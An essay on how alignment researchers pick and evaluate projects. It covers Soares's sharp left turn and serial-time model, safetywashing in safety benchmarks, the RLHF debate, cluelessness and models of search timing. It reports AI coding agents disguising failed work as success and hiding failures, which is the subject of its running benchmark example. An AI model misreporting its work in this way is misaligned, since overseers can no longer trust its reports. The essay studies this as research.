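A theory of change helps a researcher judge a project she already has in mind, while Hamming's habits were a way of finding better ones. At lunch at Bell Labs, he asked the chemists what the important problems in their field were, later which important problems they were working on, and finally why they were working on unimportant things. After that they stopped welcoming him at the table. That autumn, one of them told him that he had thought about the question all summer and found it well worth the effort, although he hadn't changed his research. Within a few months that chemist was running his group, and he later joined the National Academy of Engineering. Hamming never heard of any of the others again. The story is weak evidence that the question helped him, because a chemist who could take it well may already have been the ablest person at the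 table.

Hamming thought a problem's importance depends partly on whether anyone has a way to attack it. Anti-gravity, teleportation and time travel would all have enormous consequences, but physicists seldom work on them because they have so few clues about where to start. Hamming also requires that a problem matter, so his test doesn't excuse the habit Wentworth complains about, of looking for keys under the streetlight. He observed that most great scientists keep in mind 10 to 20 important problems they can't yet solve, and drop other work when a clue to one of them appears. He also warned that famous scientists often accept only grand problems and neglect small ones that could grow into something large.

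Richard Hamming set aside Friday afternoons, a tenth of his time, for larger questions. After lunch he still answered the telephone, but otherwise he thought only about questions like how computing would change science and what his laboratory should do with it. For the benchmark team, half a day a week would be enough to ask whether developers still make release decisions the way the team's theory of change assumes.

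Hamming also noticed that people who worked with their office doors closed got more done in a year, but later seemed to work on "slightly the wrong problems". People who left their doors open got less done but tended to work on the right ones. He claimed only a correlation, though he suspected that open doors and open minds encourage each other. He may also have seen this pattern because people with good judgement attract more visitors, or because he remembered the cases that fitted. If everyone in the corridor shares the same assumptions, an open door will not bring in much criticism.

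### Does the plan face the hard part?

Alignment researchers disagree about which problem is most important. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Nate Soares (2022) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute judges plans by whether they address what he considers the central difficulty. He expects that an AI system's abilities will at some point extend rapidly to areas far outside its training, and that its alignment will not extend with them. He calls this the sharp left turn. He compares it to human evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. After their abilities grew rapidly, largely through culture, people invented birth control, which lets them have sex without passing on their genes.

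Soares asks whether a plan would help with this difficulty if it achieved its goals. He thinks training AI systems to be truthful fails this test, because the plan gives no reason why truthfulness would survive the sharp left turn better than any other trait. Wentworth's work on natural abstractions passes, because it hypothesises that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so people could learn to recognise the concepts of even a very alien mind. Soares doubts the hypothesis, but thinks it would solve a large part of the problem if it were true.

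His test therefore separates a plan's aim from its chance of success, and he has no objection to long shots. If a hundred well-aimed projects were independent and each had a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 87%. He complains that most of the field's working hours go into projects aimed at something else.

Soares makes this case largely through dialogues with imaginary versions of other researchers, and admits he has probably misunderstood some of them. One of the people behind the truthfulness proposal replied that they had never offered it as a plan for solving the central problem.

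Many empirical researchers prefer to choose a direction based on experiments with current models. They pick the hardest problem they can state concretely, try to solve it, and use the result to decide what to work on next. Their best argument against Soares is that he judges every plan by a single forecast, so if the forecast is wrong, he will have misjudged many plans at once. One researcher whose views he had paraphrased thought his picture was perhaps 20% likely to be right. Others reject the analogy with evolution because they think training an AI system is more like a person's learning during life. Evolution shaped how people learn and what they find rewarding, but it never trained anyone's goals directly.

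Some empirical researchers add that they will change their minds if present models prove strangely hard to align. Soares replies that his view does not predict any such warning. Suppose a researcher gives his view a 20% chance of being right. If good results on present models are 90% likely under his view and 95% likely under the rival view, a good result lowers her 20% only to about 19%. Good behaviour today is therefore poor evidence against the sharp left turn. But if experiments provide so little evidence about it, they can't give Soares much reason for confidence either. He has to rely on theoretical argument, where a mistake could also go unnoticed for years.

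A researcher can use his test without accepting his forecast. She writes down what she thinks the hard part is and asks whether her project would help with it if the project fully succeeded. The benchmark team would have to admit that scores from today's agents are weak evidence about an agent after a sharp left turn. Its project makes sense only if the failures that agents hide before that point are also dangerous, for instance because developers use those agents for safety research.

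### Learning research taste

Much of the choice still depends on judgement, which researchers call research taste. It consists of the intuitions and working knowledge that guide decisions with no clear right answer, such as which problem to choose, which odd result to pursue and when to give up. Researchers acquire most of it through experience, much as a neural network learns from examples, although it can seem inborn.

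Researchers get far more practice at designing experiments than at choosing problems. A researcher who runs three experiments a week gets about 150 chances a year to learn whether she designs them well. If she chooses one major project a year, she will make only 30 such choices in a 30-year career. She may become excellent at designing experiments while remaining poor at choosing problems, and her confidence in her choices usually grows faster than their accuracy.

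A researcher can learn more from each example by writing down what she expects before she sees the result. Before asking a mentor which of two projects to pursue, she can guess the answer and the reasons for it, then study where she was wrong. She can also practise on papers by predicting their results before reading them, although she will see fewer failures because journals favour successes. These exercises can let her learn in a few months from work that took other people years.

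However, they teach her to predict what a mentor will approve or what will produce a clear result, and neither is the same as reducing risk. If her mentor has misjudged what matters, she will learn the same mistake faster. Experiments on current models could correct both of them, but only if the measurements track safety.

### When a safety score measures capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated whether common safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This gave each model a single capabilities score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in benchmark scores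 between models.

They also scored the models on safety benchmarks, arranged so that a higher score always meant safer. For each benchmark, they calculated the Spearman correlation between its scores and the capabilities scores. The correlation is 100% if both rank the models in the same order and −100% if the orders are opposite. For comparison, the SAT and ACT mathematics tests, used in American college admissions, correlate at 81.5%. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40% as low.

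| Benchmark | What a high score should indicate | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Progress on scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Freedom from social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
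| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. A developer could raise its scores on these by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. A high correlation with capability suggests that the property will improve as models become more capable, even without the project, so safety researchers may do more good elsewhere, though the property may still be important. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, because random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

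The choice of formula alone can turn a safety measure into a capability measure. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, where lower is better. This score is the sum of the model's calibration error and another term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. If one model always has 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, and another always has 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, both have zero calibration error. But the other term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second, so the more accurate model gets a better score even though it is no better calibrated. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 20.1% between accuracy and a measure of calibration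 error alone.

They concluded that verbal arguments are a poor guide to which benchmarks track capability, and that alignment theory is a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research on machine learning. The correlations support the first conclusion much better than the second, because they show what existing benchmarks measure, not whether the theorists' worries are correct. The 82.2% correlation for ETHICS even supports Soares's 2022 complaint about researchers who trained language models to answer questions about morality and called it alignment.

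The models in that study are now old, but newer work has found similar problems. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Model rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with rankings on capability benchmarks than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative. One question in BBQ, a widely reported bias test, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with results on reasoning benchmarks than with results on other bias benchmarks.

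Safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often gave conflicting results as well. Desai and colleagues do not take this as proof of bad design, because a concept such as bias may have several unrelated parts. Removing the influence of capability does not leave a single measure of safety either. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data and found that many of the benchmarks that did not track capability also had little correlation with one another, apart from three that all tested jailbreaks.

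*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found cruder faults in benchmarks for agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" flags every unsafe record and is right 52.7% of the time, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69, which is higher than five of the 21 real models scored. Another benchmark, AgentHarm, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent agent can score well.

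Small samples can mislead researchers too. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between the two benchmarks, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. Many benchmark designers would struggle to notice such an error. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues which found that only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

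The team building the benchmark for hidden failures can make some of these checks before the benchmark is finished. Desai and colleagues have published their models' scores, so the team could run a pilot version on some of the same models and see whether its results merely reproduce a capability ranking. It could also score a program that does nothing and one that always reports failure.

Suppose that one agent fails 60 of 100 tasks and hides 30 of the failures, while a more capable agent fails 20 and hides 15. The more capable agent looks better if the team measures hidden failures as a share of all tasks (15% against 30%), but worse if the team measures them as a share of failures (75% against 50%). The second measure is closer to what the team wants to know, but it still compares failures on different tasks, and the more capable agent probably failed only the harder ones. The team could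 avoid this by giving both agents the same impossible tasks, which both will fail regardless of capability.

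## Checking whether a direction could do harm

A benchmark for hidden failures could measure what its team intended and still make the world more dangerous. Developers might use it to train agents that admit their mistakes. Customers would find those agents more useful and buy more of them, giving the developers more money to build stronger systems. This would be a capabilities externality, and the team would have to judge whether it outweighed the benefit. Researchers disagree about how to make that judgment, and some doubt that anyone can.

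### Speeding up the right technologies

The usual standard is differential technological development, a term Bostrom introduced in 2002. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes and examines the passage where he introduced it. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but possible to influence which technologies came first. He wanted society to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. In biotechnology, that means promoting vaccines and diagnostic tests while delaying biological weapons. Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. A ban can be worth having even if it doesn't stop the most determined people.

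Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues later presented the principle to a wider research and policy audience and explored when it might be practical. They saw merit in counting methods and institutions as technologies too. Under that definition, developing a procedure that lets a company's safety staff delay a release is also work to speed up.

The standard is relative, so work that makes systems safer can still fail it. Performance on many safety benchmarks tends to improve with general ability. For example, image classifiers that sort pictures into categories more accurately also tend to be better at anomaly detection, which means noticing a picture that belongs to none of the categories. But the trend suggests that even a classifier that sorted perfectly would score only about 88% on anomaly detection, where guessing scores 50%. Scoring higher requires a method that improves detection more than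 the trend predicts, and only such a method counts as differential progress.

The benchmark team could run a similar test by training an agent on its tasks and then giving it ordinary programming problems. If the agent reports more of its failures but solves no more problems, the training has probably not made it much more capable. The agent may still sell better because customers trust it. The researchers who proposed this kind of test think this commercial effect is small compared with the effect of working directly on capabilities. They also warn against counting every indirect effect, because even talking about the dangers of AI might attract investment in AI.

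It is harder to say which technologies reduce risk in the long run. Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield looked purely defensive, but many analysts feared that a country safe from retaliation would be more willing to strike first. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies to promote included superintelligence, because it could help protect people from dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now agree, and wonders whether opinions follow the danger that people talk about most. He is unsure whether the category of risk-reducing technologies is defined well enough to be useful. He recommends that anyone who uses it repeat the judgement regularly and get independent evaluations from diverse sources.

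### Soares's serial-time model

Researchers often defend a project by saying it advances alignment more than it advances capabilities. Soares thinks most such projects do more harm than good, and in 2022 he used a toy model to explain why.

In the model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares considers it more realistic to imagine 1,800 people working for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years form four chunks of 25 years each. The chunks can run side by side, but each takes 25 years of serial time, which extra people cannot shorten because each step depends on the one before.

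If AGI is 26 years away, the four chunks of serial work finish with a year to spare. Now suppose that a project completes all 900 person-years of parallel work but brings AGI two years closer. The serial work still needs 25 years and has only 24, so alignment fails, because parallel work can't make up the missing year.

The result depends on the length of the chunks and on when AGI arrives:

| Years until AGI | Length of each serial chunk | If nothing changes | If AGI comes two years sooner |
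|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 25 years | 1 year to spare | 1 year short |
| 26 | 10 years | 16 years to spare | 14 years to spare |
| 40 | 25 years | 15 years to spare | 13 years to spare |
| 20 | 25 years | 5 years short | 7 years short |

With ten-year chunks, the same project could save everyone. If the field would otherwise have finished only 600 of the 900 person-years of parallel work that alignment requires, alignment would have failed without the project. The project supplies the missing work and loses two years that weren't needed.

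Even with 25-year chunks, the two lost years decide the outcome only if AGI is between 25 and 27 years away, and nobody knows the date that precisely. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now. Losing two years then lowers the chance of finishing the serial work from 62.5% to 57.5%. That loss is serious, but a project that greatly improved the odds of finishing the parallel work could be worth it. Someone who shares Petersson's working assumption of AGI within five years can't expect to finish a 25-year chunk even if she protects those two years, so she needs either a much longer delay to AGI or a plan that doesn't depend on the chunk.

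Soares bases the 25 years on the history of mathematics and physics. He thinks technical fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, and that finding better ones takes a new generation, trained in the old concepts but young enough to abandon them. Even 25 years seems fast to him, and if alignment needs three rounds of this, a huge effort in the last five years will not be enough.

One reader objected that mathematics and theory are almost the only human activities that work this way, and that engineers make much faster progress when a war brings in more people and money. A defender of the model replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what solving it would involve even in principle. Other readers thought that researchers may not need a complete theory. Methods good enough for the next generation of systems might suffice, and researchers could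 then use those systems to help align the generation after. If so, the serial chunks could be quite short. Theorists may also learn from parallel experiments which questions are worth 25 years of work.

The model also assumes that the project makes AGI arrive two years sooner. Most projects would speed it up by far less, and some might not speed it up at all. If a few slow serial steps hold up progress towards AGI, a researcher who speeds up some other part of capabilities work hardly brings AGI closer.

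Soares is much more favourable to theoretical work on how minds and agents pursue goals, even though it too could advance capabilities. He thinks this work makes more serial progress, and that the people who do it are less likely to publish a breakthrough that capabilities researchers would rush to use. His rule of thumb is that observing current systems is mostly parallel work, while developing the right concepts is mostly serial.

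### Does it matter if everything comes sooner?

Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, doubts that a small general acceleration does much harm. He expects most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems close to being dangerous, because only then can they study realistic deception and similar failures. He also thinks that faster progress later partly offsets a slowdown now. If safety researchers hold back a useful technique, people underestimate AI for longer and spend less on it, but then catch up faster once they realise this. He would rather the training runs for the first transformative systems cost $10 billion than $1 billion, since the cheaper runs would leave more room for a sudden jump in spending.

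His argument depends on which months of safety research are lost when AGI comes sooner. Suppose the safety field produces 10 units of progress a year today and will produce 100 a year just before AGI. A project adds 20 units but brings AGI six months closer. If the field grows in response to AI progress, it reaches its most productive period six months sooner, so it loses six months of work at today's rate, or 5 units, and the project is worth a net 15. If the field grows at its own pace, it loses the last six months before AGI, which would have produced 50 units, so the project leaves it 30 units worse off. The project adds the same amount to safety and to capabilities in both cases, so a researcher can't use the ratio between the two to decide whether to go ahead.

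Soares expects little time to remain once dangerous systems are close, because he thinks several groups will probably make the key discoveries at about the same time, companies will publish their insights or let others steal them, and enthusiastic people will convince themselves that it is safe to continue. Adding many researchers at that stage would help with work that can be done in parallel, but could not speed up work that has to be done in sequence. Christiano's view is therefore more plausible if the hard parts of alignment are experimental, and Soares's if they are conceptual.

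Another reader of Soares's argument thought that such reasoning can support any conclusion. Most of the ways a project might help alignment haven't happened yet, so researchers can argue either that their work does good overall or that it does harm, and they will prefer the first. This is a fair criticism of both sides. Soares's model gives different answers for 25-year and ten-year chunks, and nobody has measured how long a chunk is.

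Asking for numbers would at least help a researcher and her critics see which assumption they disagree about, though it doesn't remove the problem. For example, one reader estimated that doubling the time between understanding roughly how AGI will work and having a strong superintelligence would be worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future. Another expected that period to be negative, because people would build a superintelligence before they understood it. Estimates are more useful if the researcher writes hers down before starting the project and asks for another from someone whose salary doesn't depend on the answer.

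### The dispute over RLHF

Both sides did give numbers in the debate over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which ones people will prefer. They then train the original model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Christiano helped develop the method at OpenAI, and in 2023, soon after ChatGPT made it famous, he defended his decision to work on it.

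When Christiano began working on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in how it might go wrong. People often can't tell whether an action will have good consequences, and a system might behave well until it can overpower the people supervising it. Christiano was interested in these problems, and he wanted to make the basic method work so that researchers could start on them. Some proposed remedies also build on RLHF, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Christiano also argued that a field that avoided everything useful would end up with no experience of putting its ideas into practice.

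Critics replied that RLHF had turned an impressive but awkward language model into a product that millions of people wanted. One critic estimated ChatGPT's effect at about $10 billion of additional investment in AI, and attributed at least half of that to RLHF. Christiano first called the $10 billion figure "totally unreasonable". After learning that the critic put total AI investment for 2023 at $200–500 billion, which made the effect an increase of 2–5%, he said he was probably happy to agree.

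They still disagreed about how much sooner AGI would arrive as a result. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought much of the new money went directly towards AGI and that the release had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano's "wild guess" was that his own work on RLHF and language models from 2017 to 2020 made AGI arrive a few days sooner.

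These are two people's guesses, but they narrow the dispute. If AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now, even losing 16 weeks would lower the chance of finishing a 25-year chunk by less than one percentage point. The benefits of RLHF would not have to be enormous to outweigh that. But if ChatGPT made companies less cautious or regulation harder to pass, as the critic feared, counting weeks leaves out much of the harm.

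The two also disagreed about what would have happened without RLHF. Christiano thought that training a model on examples of good conversations would have had nearly the same effect, and that ChatGPT amazed people mainly because it was easy to use and they had not noticed earlier progress. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he believed Microsoft had trained without RLHF. It behaved so badly in early 2023 that he considered it unsellable. Others replied that Microsoft might have trained it poorly, and that the claim that it had not used RLHF was a guess.

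The critic also complained that some defenders of RLHF research argued that it mattered because it might not otherwise happen, yet excused its side effects by saying that someone else would have done it. Christiano's position was more consistent. He thought that developers would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became profitable, and that doing it earlier gave safety researchers a head start on the next problem.

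That head start was less useful than he had hoped, because debate and related methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected to start working in interesting ways. He considers this the strongest argument against his impact, since he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on something better suited to small models.

Later events supported each side on different points. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, and the critic raised his estimate of its impact by half. RLHF became a standard way to train chatbots, which fits Christiano's view that developers would have wanted it anyway. But this is weak evidence, because they adopted it after OpenAI showed it worked. Researchers who surveyed RLHF's flaws later in 2023 concluded that developers need other safeguards as well.

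Systems trained to earn high scores have also learned to earn them dishonestly. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky described models that disguise failed programming work as success. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, thinks they do this because developers trained them to produce results that score as successful. Christiano had hoped that RLHF would provide realistic examples of systems misleading their overseers, and researchers now have plenty. But companies are selling such systems before anyone has solved the problem, which is closer to what his critics feared. More than three years after Christiano defended the work on RLHF, the evidence still does not show whether it did more good than harm.

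### When nobody knows the sign

Karnofsky thinks nearly all work on AI is in this position. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether anyone could be 60% confident that a project was beneficial, or only 51%. Karnofsky said he tended to think the odds were "worse than 51/49". He expects the probability to look more like "50+ε%", or barely above half, as people learn more.

Karnofsky gives alignment research as an example of work that could do harm. If a researcher develops a promising way to stop AI systems from scheming against people, other researchers may drop a different approach that would have worked, or developers may believe the problem is solved and move on. A dictator could also use the method to keep control of his own AI systems. A safety researcher can even do harm by annoying the wrong person. Karnofsky considers such harm more likely in AI than in global health. Almost everyone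 wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, but in AI some group is usually trying to achieve the opposite of a project's aim.

His figure refers to effects on the whole future, over billions of years, and he says that handing out mosquito nets would also look close to 50/50 on that scale. He would probably agree that 60/40 is reasonable for a narrower goal. Wiblin suggested the same odds that people 20 to 50 years from now will be glad of today's alignment and security work, though he thinks most of this work will make no difference either way.

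Wiblin also found it harder to believe that doubling every kind of safety project at once would be as likely to do harm as good. Probability partly supports this, because a slight bias adds up over many steps, as it did for the 55/45 walker. If each project has a 50.5% chance of moving the world one step forward and otherwise moves it one step back, 101 independent projects have only about a 54% chance of doing good overall, but 10,000 have about an 84% chance. However, safety projects are not independent. If they all rest on the same mistaken assumption, such as that making AI systems easier to control is good, they may all move the world backwards.

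Karnofsky still works on AI safety and calls it a great cause to work in. By the m(2p − 1) formula, a probability of helping that is barely above one half can still justify the work if the possible effect is large enough. Jesse Clifton drew a different conclusion. In 2025 he stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to reduce s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025), he wrote that he had become increasingly convinced that "we are clueless about the sign" of efforts to reduce s-risk, meaning whether they can be expected to reduce or increase total suffering. He thought the same might be true of efforts to increase total welfare.

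Clifton did not claim that AI safety work does harm, or even that the Center's work did. He planned to keep contributing to the s-risk community and to stay on part-time at the Center while leading animal welfare grants at the funder Polaris Ventures. He thought his moral views were more likely to favour animal welfare work, but he wasn't confident that it avoided the same problem. The Center's other conceptual researchers had come to a similar view about s-risk, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. His successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, took the arguments seriously and agreed that the Center was probably unaware of many important considerations. They remained convinced that its mission should continue, and planned to take those concerns into account when choosing its direction.

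### Cluelessness

Clifton's word comes from a debate in moral philosophy. Almost any action has consequences that nobody can predict. A driver who stops to let someone cross the road changes the timing of that person's day, and perhaps which children they will have, with effects that continue for centuries. If the unpredictable effects are much larger than the predictable ones, it is unclear how anyone can choose an action based on its consequences.

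In her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves separates simple cases from complex ones. The driver's case is simple. He has no more reason to think that stopping will lead to the birth of a future tyrant than that driving on will, so he can treat the possibilities as equally likely and let them cancel out. Greaves argues that this reply works for simple cases. In complex cases, people have specific reasons to expect both large good effects and large bad ones, but no idea how to weigh them against each other. RLHF looks like a complex case, because there are specific arguments both that it helped researchers study failures and that it helped start a race.

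Being unable to weigh the reasons is different from believing that the odds are exactly even. Suppose a project will do either 100 units of good or 100 units of harm, and a researcher is sure that the probability of good is 0.5. The project's expected value is zero, so a guaranteed extra benefit of 1 unit would make it worth doing. If instead every probability from 0.3 to 0.7 seems equally defensible to her, the expected value could be anywhere from −40 to +40. The extra unit moves that range to between −39 and +41, so she still can't tell whether the project is worth doing.

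*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects the distinction and argues that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. If she cannot separate out the simple cases, ordinary choices like the driver's are in doubt too. Others also deny that the two kinds of case differ in principle, but think people can always form a best estimate, however rough, and act on it. A reader of Clifton's announcement replied instead that people can influence the far future only negligibly, so they can judge an action well enough by its effects over the next hundred years or so.

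The last reply is the most useful to someone choosing between safety projects. She may be clueless about how her work will affect the next billion years but still have good reason to believe that it makes an AI catastrophe in the next thirty years less likely. To act on that belief, she has to accept that preventing such a catastrophe is good, which Karnofsky himself is not entirely sure of. He mentions that AI systems might turn out to be kinder and wiser than the people they replaced. Cluelessness is also no argument for doing nothing, since nobody can predict the long-run effects of inaction either.

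### Working while the sign is unclear

A researcher can ask what would happen without her project, and use the same answer to judge both its benefits and its harms. Mainstream research usually brings both forward only a little, because someone else is likely to have the same idea within months or years. Soares points out that unusual research is less likely to bring AGI closer, but could bring it much closer if it does. A 1% chance of bringing AGI two years closer and a 50% chance of bringing it two weeks closer both shorten the time available by about one week on average, so the question matters for both kinds of research.

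While it is unclear whether the project would do more good than harm, she can keep it small and easy to reverse. The benchmark team could start with a few dozen tasks and test only agents that are already on sale. It could decide in advance to stop if training an agent on the tasks improves its programming more than its honesty. A review by someone outside the team, on a fixed date, would make it harder to explain away a bad result. Staying small delays any benefit, which matters a lot if AGI is close. It causes much less delay in serial work, where more people would not help anyway. In Soares's model, four people could do all of the serial research if they started early enough.

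Whether to publish is a separate decision from whether to do the research, because a team can abandon a pilot but can't take back a method once others have copied it. But secrecy keeps outsiders from finding mistakes in the work and regulators from acting on the results. The benchmark team therefore has to decide separately about the findings, the tasks and the training method. It might publish how often agents hide their failures, share the tasks privately with developers who agree not to train on them, and withhold any training method that makes agents more capable.

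Finally, the researcher should count the harm of doing nothing. Soares uses his model to warn about lost time, but in it alignment also fails if nobody does the 900 person-years of parallel work. He believes if the future goes well, it will mostly be because researchers made major progress on alignment in the coming years and decades. If the benchmark team gives up, developers will keep selling coding agents, and their customers may discover hidden failures only when something important breaks. The team should weigh the harm its benchmark might do against that outcome, not against a world without coding agents.

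## How long to search before committing to a direction

Each month the benchmark team spends comparing directions delays the benchmark by a month. If the team searches for too long, advanced AI may arrive before the team has produced anything, but if it commits too early, it may work for years on the wrong problem. How long it should search depends on how good its current idea is, how quickly searching improves that idea, and how much time is left before advanced AI arrives.

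### Why timing changes the value of work

In the July 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord argued that the value of an hour's work depends heavily on when someone does it. One reason to wait is that people see distant problems poorly, which Ord calls nearsightedness. A researcher might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then find that another risk mattered more, that regulation was a better approach, or that mainstream researchers would have done her work anyway. She would have achieved more by starting later, when she knew more.

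Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He gave no calculation, but a figure that low is easy to reach. The research could address the wrong risk, take the wrong approach, duplicate what others would do, or be much easier with later tools. If each possibility halves the expected value, a sixteenth remains.

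Four other effects favour starting early:

- Course setting is work that finds out which way later work should go. If a field is training specialists for the wrong problem, more people will have to retrain for every year the mistake continues.
- Self-improvement covers lasting gains in skill, influence or efficiency. Someone who takes a degree at 20 has longer to use it than someone who takes it at 50.
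- Growth increases the labour available later. Ord thought that an early hour spent persuading others to join a cause could very well produce a hundred extra hours of work.
- Serial depth is the number of stages that must follow one another, as the storeys of a skyscraper do. Ord was least certain about this effect. The business examples he knew of needed a head start of a couple of years at most, far less than the 25-year chunks in Soares's model.

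Ord guessed that early work on growth or course setting could produce ten times as much value. If he was comparing both guesses with specific research done at the right time, an hour of growth or course setting in 2014 was worth more than a hundred hours of specific research that year.

In a survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and leading AI researchers gave 2050. Ord therefore placed most of the risk from AI 25 to 35 years away. He recommended more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, and more specific research in the decades after that. In the meantime, people could also build money and influence, which would be useful whatever the problem turned out to be.

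He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was credible, earn academic respect or give a movement something to gather around. One reader of the version he cross-posted from the Global Priorities Project went further, arguing that concrete research teaches people things they could never learn by planning. The reader also thought that interesting research attracts researchers, while talk about research attracts people who like to talk, and that a movement that puts off its real work may disband before doing it.

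### A model of searching and working

A simple model shows how the time left affects the choice. Its numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that a researcher has T years before advanced AI arrives. Her best current direction has quality q, where 1 is the best direction available and 0 is a direction that does nothing about the risk. She searches for s years and then works on the best direction she has found. The value of her work is

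value = (T − s) × (1 − (1 − q)e⁻ˢ)

The first factor is the time she has left for work, and the second is the quality of her direction after the search. Each year of searching removes about 63% of the remaining gap between her direction and the best one. If she starts at zero on a scale where the best direction scores 1, she reaches 0.63 after one year and 0.86 after two.

At the best stopping point, a little more searching would improve her direction by just enough to make up for the lost working time. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − q)(T − s + 1) = eˢ, and solving this numerically gives the best search times in years:

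| Quality of current direction (q) | 2 years left | 5 years left | 10 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

With two years left, someone whose direction is already at q = 0.7 should start work immediately. Someone with no useful direction should search for about ten months, even though that takes 40% of her time. With ten years left, she should search for longer, but that takes only 22% of her time. Short deadlines are therefore a reason to act at once only for people who already have a good direction. In this model, searching is worthwhile only if q is below T/(T + 1), where T is the number of years left. This threshold is 0.67 for two years and 0.91 for ten.

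The results are sensitive to how much a year of searching teaches her. If it closed only a tenth of the gap, the researcher at 0.7 should start immediately even with ten years left. Searching may be about that slow in alignment, where feedback on directions is poor. If her current direction is harmful, she should search for longer. At q = −0.5 with two years left, the best search takes 1.1 years. The model also treats searching and working as separate activities, although a small pilot can do some of both.

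She doesn't know T either. Suppose two years and ten years are equally likely. As long as she stops searching before the earlier date, she can use their average, six years, in the formula. At q = 0.7 she should search for about eight months. At q = 0 she should search for 1.7 years, which would leave her only about four months of work if AI came early.

### When advanced AI might arrive

Forecasters disagree widely about T, partly because they are predicting different events. Some of the shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed AI development by a substantial amount. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on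 AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts had changed a lot in a year. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. At that time Kokotajlo, the member expecting the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

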